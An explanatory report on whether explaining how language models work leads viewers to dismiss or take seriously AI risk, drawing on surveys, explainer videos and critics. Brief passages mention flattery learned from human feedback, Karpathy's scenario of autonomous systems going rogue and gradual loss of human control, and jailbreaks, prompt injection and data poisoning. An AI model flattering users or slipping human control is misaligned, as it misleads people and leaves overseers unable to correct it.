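# Does explaining how language models work lead viewers to dismiss AI risk?

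## How a language model produces text, and the two claims about explaining it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Teachers, journalists and video makers have explained to millions of people how the models work, usually starting with next-word prediction. People who follow the public argument over AI disagree about how that explanation affects viewers. Some expect viewers who have seen the arithmetic to conclude that AI risk is nothing to fear. Others expect them to notice that nobody, including the companies that build the models, can say what most of the arithmetic is for. In this report, AI risk means the risk of catastrophe or of people losing control of advanced AI, unless the text names another harm.

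### From text to the next word

The program first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loyola Marymount University's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, give the example of "unbelievably", which might become "un", "believ" and "ably". The program then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers, called matrices, and mixes information between positions in the text, so "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "river" than beside "paycheck". Simple non-linear functions sit between the multiplications; without them, all the multiplications would be equivalent to a single one.

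The entries in the matrices are the model's parameters, and they determine its output. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters in just under 28,000 matrices (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*).

After the last layer, the list of numbers at the final position has to hold whatever the model needs in order to predict the next token. One more matrix, with a row for every token in the vocabulary, turns that list into scores. A toy version fits on a few lines. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", the vocabulary has only three words, and the final list is just (1, 2). The matrix has the rows (0, 1) for "sofa", (1, 0) for "roof" and (2, −1) for "moon". To multiply, take each row, multiply its entries by the matching entries of the list, and add:

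- sofa: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2
- roof: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1
- moon: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0

Scores are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to 1. A formula called softmax converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ (e^2 + e^1 + e^0)

The three powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.11. "Sofa" gets a probability of 0.67, "roof" 0.24 and "moon" 0.09. The program then draws one word at random with those odds. If it draws "roof", the text becomes "The cat slept on the roof", and the program repeats the whole computation on the longer text to choose the next word. Before softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "sofa" rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51.

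GPT-3 does the same thing at a larger scale. Its last matrix has 50,257 rows of 12,288 numbers each, or about 618 million parameters for this one step. *Transformers* (2025), a set of University of Oxford lecture slides, writes the step as z = W h, where h is the final list, W is the matrix and z is the scores. Anyone with enough patience could do this arithmetic by hand, but they wouldn't learn from it why the matrix holds the numbers it does.

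### How training sets the numbers

An algorithm, not a person, sets the parameters. They start out random, and the untrained model produces gibberish. During training, the algorithm gives the model a passage with the next word hidden and compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word. The toy model gave "roof" a probability of 0.24. If "roof" was the next word, the error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is about 1.41. For every parameter, the algorithm works out which direction of change would increase the error and moves the parameter slightly the other way. If the probability of "roof" rose to 0.50, the error would fall to 0.69.

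Training a large model takes trillions of such corrections. Sanderson and Sun (2024) estimate in *Large Language Models explained briefly* that a person doing a billion additions and multiplications a second would need well over 100 million years to complete the calculations for that training.

Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small and old model. It continued the sentence with an invented political biography and never supplied a name. In the text the model had learned from, a phrase like that is more often followed by more prose than by an answer. Loyola Marymount University notes that a base model may also respond to a question with five more questions, as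 if continuing a quiz.

Post-training turns the model into one that follows instructions. Developers first train it further on examples of good behaviour. They then use reinforcement learning, which, unlike the earlier training, has no reference text to match. The model writes a complete answer, and a person, another AI model or an automatic check (such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is right) scores it. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers largely use this method, on problems with checkable answers, to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Other software can then let a model search the web or run programs.

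Post-training changes which outputs the parameters favour, but the model still scores the possible next tokens, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, draws one token, and repeats. Whether "it predicts the next word" is still a fair description of the result is disputed. Piper calls it false of today's assistants, while a reader replied under her article that every stage of training leaves a next-token predictor with shifted probabilities. The two do not disagree about the steps. Still, a video that stops at the base model leaves out the training that produced the chatbot its viewers use.

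### The two claims

The dismissal claim is that seeing these steps makes viewers more likely to dismiss AI risk as not worth their attention. The opacity claim is that seeing them shows viewers how little anyone understands about what the parameters do, which leaves them more concerned, or at least more cautious. Both claims are about the video's effect on viewers, and either could be true whether or not the viewers' reaction is justified.

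Support for the dismissal claim comes partly from people who hope that explaining the mechanics will calm the debate. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport urges readers to look at how the model works, and describes a fixed network that cannot want, plot or plan, though he grants in the same post that the technology carries risks. Support also comes from people who dislike the effect. Piper writes that the next-word description would, "if true", be grounds to dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings that AIs might act against human interests. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists among common errors the idea that AI could never be dangerous because it is "just math".

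The same page, If Anyone Builds It's *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, also makes the opacity claim. It recommends learning a little about the models "so that you can see how little anybody knows about modern AI". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expresses a similar view in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He reports that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand their own systems, and he thinks they are right to be. He contrasts these systems with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. A language model contains only "vast matrices of billions of numbers", which somehow produce its output.

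None of this is evidence about viewers, with the partial exception of Amodei's remark, which describes a reaction he has encountered. But the people he describes are alarmed to hear that developers don't understand their own models. Watching someone multiply a matrix is a different experience, and a video can show the multiplication without mentioning this. People can read every parameter of a model and still not know why it gave a particular output. The worked example above does not show this opacity, so someone has to point it out.

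The two claims also seem to assume different viewers. Dismissal is most plausible in viewers who thought of the chatbot as a mysterious mind and then learn that it works by multiplying numbers. Learning that the model is opaque should unsettle viewers who thought of it as ordinary software that engineers wrote line by line and could explain. An audience presumably contains both kinds of viewer, so a study could find no average change in concern even if each claim were true of half the audience.

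### Weizenbaum on explaining away

The idea that explaining a machine makes it seem less impressive is about as old as chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and used rules to build a reply from the pieces. "It seems that you hate me" could come back as "What makes you think I hate you". The largest dictionary he had tried held about 50 keywords.

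Weizenbaum (1966) opens *ELIZA* with a maxim he attributes to others: "It is said that to explain is to explain away." He agrees with it, at least for computer programs. Once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, its "magic crumbles away" and leaves a collection of procedures, "each quite comprehensible". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum says he wants his paper to do this to ELIZA.

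People who cite the maxim in support of the dismissal claim stretch it in two ways. Weizenbaum says that explaining a program takes away its credit for intelligence, but he does not suggest that the observer feels any safer. The danger he raises, near the end of the paper, is too much trust. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and hence perhaps of judgment that deserves to be believed, at a time when people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. "A certain danger lurks there," Weizenbaum wrote. On that view, explanation protects people by removing trust that the machine has not earned.

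The other stretch is applying a point about ELIZA to a modern model. Someone wrote ELIZA's rules, and a patient reader could follow each one, but nobody wrote the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3. A viewer might correctly think "I could have written that" about the softmax formula, but not about the numbers that go into it.

The maxim also didn't hold reliably for ELIZA's own users. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that their sense of intimacy with the program survived Weizenbaum's explanations of how it worked. His secretary had watched him build it over many months, and she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. These are anecdotes about a few people, but they count against the idea that explaining a program automatically breaks its spell. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind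 the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* describes how Weizenbaum, after explaining away his own program, went on to warn the public about AI.

### Five outcomes that often get run together

"It made people take AI less seriously" can mean at least five things, and a researcher would need a different question for each.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Mind attribution | Can the model have intentions, remember things or feel tired? |
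| Trust in outputs | Would you rely on its answer to a factual question? |
| Belief about capabilities | Which tasks can it do, or will it do soon? |
| Perceived risk | How likely is a given harm, and how serious would it be? |
| Support for regulation | Should governments restrict how companies build or use it? |

Even the first of these has parts. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separate "experience", such as emotion and consciousness, from "intelligence", such as reasoning and planning. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 300 US residents in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. A lesson on matrix multiplication might well lower that figure, and could do so without changing anyone's view of whether ChatGPT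 can write working code.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video gave a mechanical explanation, an account of the steps that produce the text. The machine and tool videos affected how people thought and felt about the models, including their trust in the outputs, but did not change their beliefs about the models' mental capacities. The first of the two studies asked about 40 mental capacities and five other attitudes, but not about catastrophe or regulation, so a change in trust in that study cannot be used as a measure of whether viewers dismiss AI risk.

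People's beliefs about how capable AI is depend on more than their understanding of how it works. The name of the technology also matters. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "sophisticated statistical models". Whether people think a system is capable is also a separate question from whether they think it is good or bad. In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts public talk about AI by valence (roughly, whether AI is good), effectiveness (whether it works) and trajectory (where it is heading), and uses the three to compare narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy.

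A person can worry about some AI risks and dismiss others. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport rejects the extinction scenarios but calls the prospect of more AI-driven cyberattacks "plenty worrisome". A survey that asked him only whether AI is dangerous would record a yes and miss that he rejects the extinction scenarios. People can also support regulating AI without attributing a mind to it. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) insist that generative AI does not learn, think or decide as people do. They object to language suggesting that it does, partly because such language lets large technology companies steer the debate over regulating it.

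A video explaining how a language model works can change one of a viewer's opinions without changing the others, because each conclusion depends on an assumption that the explanation doesn't include. To conclude that the model feels nothing because it multiplies matrices, a viewer has to believe that feeling requires more than multiplication. To conclude from this that the model is safe, the viewer also has to believe that only something with feelings or wishes can do great harm, and someone worried about criminals using AI has no reason to believe that. A viewer who learns that the model draws its words at random may trust it less and therefore want stricter rules about where hospitals and courts can use it.

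## What viewers believe beforehand and what explainer videos tell them

Most people who sit down to watch a video about next-word prediction already have some idea of how a chatbot works, and it is usually wrong. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and made the full dataset public. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education scholar Punya Mishra's blog, breaks down the answers. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions with it. Far fewer knew what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

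| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relaying an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

In a separate question, the pollsters asked how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39% correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers wrote down rules, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The same person could therefore believe in both the database and the programmers' rules.

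Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people what happens when they press enter. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. But frequent users did better on how the systems learn, as did college graduates and members of Gen Z, while older people tended to pick the programmers' rules. Only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI making things up, and 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind. Users (49%) did no better than non-users (52%) at identifying the correct meaning.

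The database answer is wrong about how the model produces its sentences, but it is reasonable, since many chatbots can search the web and show links to what they found. The survey doesn't measure how many people imagine that a chatbot has a mind, which matters for the dismissal claim. The four answers in the table add up to 100%, and none of them is that the chatbot thinks a question over as a person would. The smaller survey, in which 67% attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, suggests that many people do imagine a mind, at least a little. Someone could easily believe both that a chatbot is slightly conscious and that it looks things up.

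No newer survey seems to have asked people how chatbots work. The closest is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten people think first of chatbots when they hear "AI", while 8% think of robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in 2024 to 87% in 2026. YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 what the letters "LLM" stand for, which tests vocabulary. People have become more familiar with chatbots, but even regular users in 2025 were mostly wrong about how they work.

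### How the starting belief could change the effect

Suppose three people see a screenshot of a chatbot threatening its user and then watch the same short video about how language models work.

The first viewer thought the chatbot was a kind of mind and its threat was a sign that it wished someone harm. She learns that the program assigns a probability to every possible next word and picks one using those probabilities. The threat now looks to her like text that tends to follow what the user had typed. If she was afraid because she thought the chatbot wished someone harm, she may well stop worrying.

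The second viewer thought programmers had written rules for the chatbot, so he took the threat for a bug, a bad line of code that someone could find and delete. He learns from the video that no person chose the parameters and that no such line exists. Developers can train the model further and test whether the threats stop, but that is much less reassuring than deleting a bad line.

The third viewer, like the largest group in the Searchlight survey, pictured the chatbot as a database. She learns that the threat was not stored anywhere, and neither were the answers she relied on for medical advice. She will probably trust the chatbot less. It is harder to predict how dangerous she will think AI is, because she might find it less impressive if it only guesses, or more impressive if it can compose things nobody has written.

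These are guesses about viewers, but some evidence supports the difference between the first two. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) on how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Users who had a computer science background or a lot of practice with language models treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices treated it as something the model had done of its own accord, found it uncanny and came away with a more general fear of AI. This fits the idea that a mechanical picture of the model calms people, but experts and novices also differ in many other ways, and the work didn't test whether watching a video makes people calmer.

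Viewers of these videos also differ from national survey respondents. Someone who chooses a three-hour lecture on neural networks probably knows more about the subject and is more interested in it than the average respondent, so the survey's percentages are only a rough guide to what any video's audience believes beforehand.

### 3Blue1Brown's short introduction

Grant Sanderson runs 3Blue1Brown, a YouTube channel of animated mathematics. His *Large Language Models explained briefly* came out in November 2024 and lasts about seven and a half minutes. Justin Sun adapted it into a written lesson with nearly the same wording.

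Sanderson begins by asking the viewer to imagine a film script of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, with the assistant's reply torn off. The viewer also has a "magical machine" that predicts the next word of any text, and can finish the scene by feeding in the script, adding the predicted word, and repeating. Sanderson says this is exactly what happens when someone uses a chatbot. The torn script helps explain why a text predictor seems to have a character. The developer supplies a text with an assistant in it, and the program predicts what such an assistant would say.

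He spends more than two minutes on pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. He says that a person reading day and night would need over 2,600 years to get through the text used to train GPT-3. He compares the model's parameters to dials on a big machine and says that no human ever deliberately sets them. A viewer who believed that the model follows rules written by programmers would hear that belief contradicted about two minutes into the video.

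Sanderson spends 29 seconds on post-training, from 3:45 to 4:14. He calls it "just as important" as pre-training and says that completing a random passage from the internet is a very different goal from being a good assistant. He describes workers flagging unhelpful or problematic predictions and making corrections that further change the parameters. He doesn't mention agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, or the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which were new when the video came out. A viewer in late 2026 learns accurately how a chatbot chooses its next word but gets an incomplete account of how developers train it and what it can do.

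Near the end, at 6:28, Sanderson says that researchers design the framework for each step, but the model's specific behaviour is an "emergent phenomenon" that results from how training tuned hundreds of billions of parameters together. He says this makes it "incredibly challenging" to work out why the model makes the predictions it does. The point takes about 20 seconds. He introduces it with "it's important to understand" but doesn't say what anyone should conclude from it. His next sentence is about how fluent, fascinating and useful the generated words are.

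So the same video contains material for both the dismissal claim and the opacity claim. It has much more for the dismissal claim, if only because explaining the steps takes longer than saying that nobody can fully interpret them.

Some viewers see the animation without having looked for it. The Computer History Museum (2024) in Mountain View, California, announced that it had worked with 3Blue1Brown on an animation explaining language models for its exhibition "Chatbots Decoded", which opened on the day the video was released. Visitors can also type to ELIZA and talk to Ameca, a humanoid robot. In its introduction to the exhibition, the museum tells them that chatbots "aren't conscious, simply remarkable fusions of math, data, and computing power". Sanderson makes no claim about consciousness in the video, so a visitor who leaves convinced that chatbots have no inner life may have got that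 idea from the museum's introduction rather than from the mathematics.

### Karpathy's two lectures

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has made two much longer introductions for general audiences. The first, *Intro to Large Language Models* (Karpathy, 2023), is a one-hour talk based on one he had given at a conference on AI security.

Karpathy's video starts by describing a language model as two files, which makes the technology sound small. For Llama 2 70B, whose parameters Meta had released to the public, one file holds the 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. The other holds the code that runs them, about 500 lines of C. Someone with both files can run the model on their own computer without an internet connection. Getting the parameters is the expensive part. Karpathy estimates that it took about 6,000 specialised chips,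 12 days and $2 million, and he describes the result as a kind of zip file of the internet. Unlike a real zip file, it loses most of the detail, so what remains is closer to a vague memory than to a copy. This explanation directly corrects viewers who imagined a database.

Karpathy introduces prediction with the example "cat sat on a", after which the network might give "mat" a 97% chance of coming next. He then explains why such a simple task produces such a capable system. He marks the most informative words on a Wikipedia page about Ruth Handler, such as her name and dates. To predict those words well, the network has to learn facts about her, and to do the same across the whole internet it has to learn a great deal about the world. Sanderson only hints at this when he says that trained models also make reasonable predictions on text they have never seen. A viewer who follows Karpathy's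 argument has less reason to dismiss a model as just predicting the next word.

He discusses opacity for nearly three minutes, starting about eleven minutes in. He says engineers know every mathematical operation in the network and how to adjust the parameters to improve its predictions, but not how the parameters work together to produce them. His example is a failure in GPT-4, then the best model available. When he asked, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Someone who pictured the model's knowledge as a table of facts would not expect that. He advises viewers to think of language models as "mostly inscrutable artifacts", unlike a car, whose parts engineers understand. He adds that interpretability researchers, who try to find out what the parts of a network compute, have succeeded only partly.

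Karpathy concludes from the models' opacity that people need sophisticated tests to measure a model's behaviour in many situations, because they can't read off what it will do. This doesn't amount to saying that the models are dangerous or that there is nothing to worry about.

In the talk, Karpathy spends three and a half minutes on the question-and-answer examples that turn a base model into an assistant, and covers training on human preferences in a short appendix. He discusses stronger forms of reinforcement learning as a future possibility. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, could improve by playing because every game ends in a win or a loss, but Karpathy points out that most uses of language have no score that is as reliable and easy to compute. The talk has no chapter on agents, but he spends about six minutes on models that use search engines, calculators and computer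 code, and three more on the idea of a language model as the core of a new kind of operating system.

Karpathy spends nearly 13 minutes, more than a fifth of the hour, on security. A viewer who stopped after the part about the two files would miss this section. It covers jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training; prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read; and data poisoning, which plants harmful material in the training data.

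Karpathy's second introduction, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), lasts three and a half hours. He explains prediction slowly, starting with how web pages are collected and filtered. He shows a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, then trains a copy of GPT-2 on screen so viewers can watch its output change from random text to something a little like English. He says the network is a fixed mathematical expression with no memory of its own, and that its "neurons" are far simpler than those in a brain. He also shows a small example of such an expression and says it is "not very scary", referring to the algebra.

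Karpathy's video differs most from the earlier ones in how much time it gives to later training. Its chapters on reinforcement learning, including training on human feedback, run for about 62 minutes, while Sanderson's video spends 29 seconds on all of post-training. This changes how Karpathy can describe the finished product. In his summary, he says that ChatGPT continues a list of tokens "like a token autocomplete", and that an ordinary reply is best understood as a simulation of a person whom OpenAI hired to write ideal answers. He then says that this description no longer fits "thinking" models, because practice on large sets of problems has led them to discover ways of reasoning that no human labeller showed them. In principle, he says, they could come up with analogies that no person has thought of. He leaves open how far those skills carry over to tasks without checkable answers, such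 as creative writing.

Karpathy's video spends less than two minutes on agents, in a preview near the end. He expects people to supervise systems that work for minutes or hours, and he suggests that companies will talk about human-to-agent ratios as factories talk about human-to-robot ratios. This part of the video has become outdated fastest. In his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he was already using coding agents every day and called them extremely impressive, though he thought it would take about a decade before they could do the work of an employee.

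The summary of the second lecture replaces the earlier phrase "inscrutable artifacts" with a comparison to Swiss cheese. A model can solve Olympiad problems and then fail to tell whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and users won't know in advance where the holes are. The lecturer tells viewers to check the model's work and take responsibility for what they do with it.

| | Sanderson and Sun | Karpathy, 2023 | *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* |
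|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 7½ minutes | 1 hour | 3½ hours |
| First picture of the model | A machine that completes a torn script | Two files on a laptop | A text box, then a download of the internet |
| Reinforcement learning | Human feedback only, within 29 seconds on post-training | Human feedback in an appendix; AlphaGo as a guide to the future | About 62 minutes |
| Agents | Not covered | Tools and an "operating system", about 9 minutes | Under 2 minutes, as a preview |
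| Limits of understanding or prediction | "Emergent phenomenon", about 20 seconds | "Inscrutable artifacts", nearly 3 minutes | Unpredictable failures, in the closing summary |

An experiment that showed people one of these videos would therefore test more than the effect of explaining the mechanics. Two groups of viewers could both learn that a model predicts the next token, while only one group also hears that reasoning models go beyond imitation, or that attackers can plant instructions in a web page.

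### Autocomplete as a warning

Some teachers choose the autocomplete description because they want people to be more careful. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of an online course by Bergstrom and West, has readers finish a sentence about a horse and a cow who return home to the ____. Most people fill in "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West write that language models are "fundamentally" autocomplete systems like the one on a phone, though vastly more powerful.

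Bergstrom and West describe both the base model and the training that follows it. They say that a chatbot that was merely a text predictor couldn't simulate conversation so well, and that training on human feedback teaches it what people want to hear. People like agreement and praise, so the model learns to flatter them. Bergstrom and West also object to the chat window, which they call a "marketing masterstroke" by AI companies, because it leads users to expect a conversation partner when they are using a text predictor.

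They warn against misplaced trust. They write that language models have no fundamental sense of truth and falsehood, and that readers shouldn't let impressive results persuade them that the models understand human experience or can reason logically. The claim about reasoning has not held up well. In early 2025, Karpathy was already describing models that learned their own problem-solving strategies, and Patel opens a later interview with Sanderson by discussing AI's discovery of new mathematical proofs. The warning about trust doesn't depend on the claim about reasoning, because a model that can prove a theorem can still flatter its user or invent a reference.

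A reader who accepted the whole lesson would think chatbots have less of a mind, trust their answers less and worry more about being misled. They might also reject the idea that people could lose control of AI, because a system that can't reason is unlikely to outmanoeuvre anyone. Bergstrom and West don't draw that conclusion in the lesson, but if readers do, its warning about being misled will have made them less worried about losing control of AI.

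### What the video makers say about purpose and risk

Karpathy explains the mechanics so that viewers will use the models well, which is neither of the two effects people argue about. At the start of the 2025 lecture, he says he hopes to give them "mental models" for thinking about a tool he describes as magical in some respects, with a lot of sharp edges. At the end, he calls it an extremely exciting time, expects AI to create a huge amount of wealth, and repeats that people shouldn't trust the models fully.

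Karpathy also seems to simplify for the pleasure of it. In 2026 he published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains and runs a tiny language model. He calls it an art project and the product of a "decade-long obsession" with reducing these systems to their essentials. He writes that it contains the full algorithm and that everything else is just efficiency. But in his 2023 talk he said that the "magic" is in the parameters, and the 200 lines contain none of the parameters that a company gets from months of training. Someone who overlooks this could take his description of *microgpt* to mean that there is little more to understand about a large model.

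He has been fairly direct about AI risk, though not where his lectures explain how models work. In the interview with Patel, he describes superintelligence as a continuation of centuries of automation. He doubts there will be a sudden jump and expects economic growth to stay on its usual path. He also says that he starts to get nervous about some scenarios, and that the most likely outcome is a "gradual loss of control and understanding of what's happening".

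Patel objected that losing control and losing understanding are two different things. He gave the example of the President of the United States, who has a great deal of power but not necessarily a matching level of understanding. Karpathy agreed with the distinction and said that he expected people to lose both. He imagines many competing systems that become more and more autonomous, some of which go rogue while others fight them off. Even if each system acts for some person or group, society as a whole could lose control of the outcome. He also means a broader loss of understanding than the opacity in his 2023 talk, which was that engineers couldn't explain what the parameters do. He describes people adding automated systems to everything until very few of them understand how it all fits together.

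Karpathy has probably done as much as anyone to teach the public that a language model is a file of numbers and a short program, and he thinks a loss of control is likely. He is only one expert, though, and his opinion doesn't show what his viewers believe.

Sanderson's position on AI risk is unknown. He doesn't mention the subject in the short video, and there is no known statement by him elsewhere about it or about whether the mechanics should reassure people. His silence isn't evidence that he thinks the risk is small or that he is privately worried. He is clearly interested in what the models can do. When he spoke to Patel, he was working on a project to document AI's progress in mathematics, and they discussed whether people would understand an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

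## The argument that a text predictor cannot be dangerous

A viewer who comes away from one of these videos feeling reassured may have reasoned like this:

1. A language model only predicts text.
2. Something that only predicts text has no understanding and no goals.
3. Something with no understanding and no goals cannot threaten anyone.

A person who accepts all three premises has to conclude that a language model cannot threaten anyone. But the videos supply at most the first premise. Viewers already believe the other two, or pick them up from critics of AI who write for a general audience.

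### The critics behind the premises

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, before ChatGPT was released. In her slides on the paper, Bender, a linguist, defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance in choosing words. She argues that the reader supplies the meaning, because people can't help making sense of text that looks like language.

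Her case for this rests on what a model learns from, not on how simple its arithmetic is. In a lecture, Bender (2026) goes back to a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Koller, which argues that language pairs forms (sounds or letters) with meanings, and that a model trained to predict text receives only the forms. Bender and Koller imagined an extremely intelligent octopus that listens in on messages passing through an undersea cable. It could learn which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything the messages are about. In her view, children aren't a counterexample, because they learn language while interacting with other people in a shared world.

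Tyler Austin Harper made similar claims to a wider audience in a June 2025 Atlantic article arguing that AI is a con. Piper quotes it at length in The Argument. Harper writes that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they produce writing "by making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". According to Piper, Harper has since promoted the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. That dispute is about what AI can do, and a reader would have to make a further inference to reach a conclusion about AI risk.

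Bender and her co-authors think that something without understanding can still do harm. Their title includes the word "dangers", and Bender's slides list harms such as denigration, stereotyping and hate speech. Another harm comes from people mistaking the output for a person's words. Bender told the University of Washington's news service, "It has no idea what it's saying. There's no there there." In her account, this lack of understanding is a large part of what makes the text hazardous.

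Bender does dismiss AI risk in the sense of catastrophe or loss of control. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of her podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna, presents Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI as part of his "descent into doomerism". Their book, *The AI Con*, divides much of the field into "boosters", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect collapse or extinction. Bender also told KQED that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. So the best-known defender of the first two premises rejects the conclusion as it stands, and would accept it only if "threaten" meant the scenarios that worry the doomers.

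### Does the model only predict text?

Piper disputes the first premise. She classes the next-word description as "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but give well-read people the wrong idea. To support this, she compares the GPT-2 base model with Claude, a current assistant. When she asked GPT-2 who was president in 1880 and told it to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of the passage and continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Claude tried to do what she asked and wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, though the metre was off, as Claude pointed out when she asked for a critique.

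The comparison shows that today's assistants don't behave like GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence of why, because the models differ in size and age as well as in post-training, and Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak text predictor. A fairer test would compare a large base model with the assistant that the same company made from it. Large base models can do much more than ramble. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how a model can translate a sentence by continuing the pattern in a prompt that first gives a few English sentences with their French translations. This ability appeared mostly in larger models such as GPT-3, before anyone had turned them into chatbots. Piper's claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from later training therefore looks too strong.

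She also argues that a chatbot will produce highly unpredictable text if asked, which would be odd for a device that can only give the likeliest continuation. This isn't much of a problem for her opponents, because the request is part of the text, and one should expect strange words to follow it.

The reader who defended Harper replied that every stage of training leaves a next-token predictor, and that nearly all the information was in the base model anyway. The reply describes the output correctly, but after reinforcement learning the probabilities are no longer predictions in the ordinary sense. In the worked example, the toy model gave "roof" a probability of 0.24, which could be checked against how often "roof" comes next in the kind of text the model learned from. Suppose developers then use reinforcement learning, "sofa" keeps earning high scores, and its probability climbs to 0.95.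 Writers use "sofa" no more often than before, so 0.95 is badly wrong as a forecast of what people write. The training has still worked as intended, because the probability now measures how strongly the model favours a choice.

A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction. In his view, the claim that a model solely predicts the likelihood of a token from its context "just seems correct" for models that have only been pretrained, but no longer applies after post-training.

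"It only predicts text" can mean that the model outputs next-token probabilities, which is true of every chatbot. It can also mean that the model only reproduces what people would probably have written, which is roughly true of a base model and false of an assistant. The form of a model's output is weak evidence about what the model can't do. A person dictating a letter also produces one word at a time, but that doesn't show that they have no plan for the next paragraph.

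### Do predictors lack understanding and goals?

Even if a language model only predicts text, whether it can understand anything is a separate question. The philosophers Millière and Buckner think many people answer it with a bad inference, which they call the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes the system in less abstract terms (statistical calculations, linear algebra, next-token prediction) and concludes that it can't have some mental capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is a collection of neurons firing.

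Millière and Buckner accept that such an argument is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of hammers and strings, or of matrices, is inherently incapable of the thing in question. For some capacities, that evidence is easy to give. A piano, for example, cannot hold a note at constant volume because a struck string fades. For language models, they argue, the design, size, training data and training objective usually don't provide such evidence, so one has to examine how a trained model behaves and what happens inside it.

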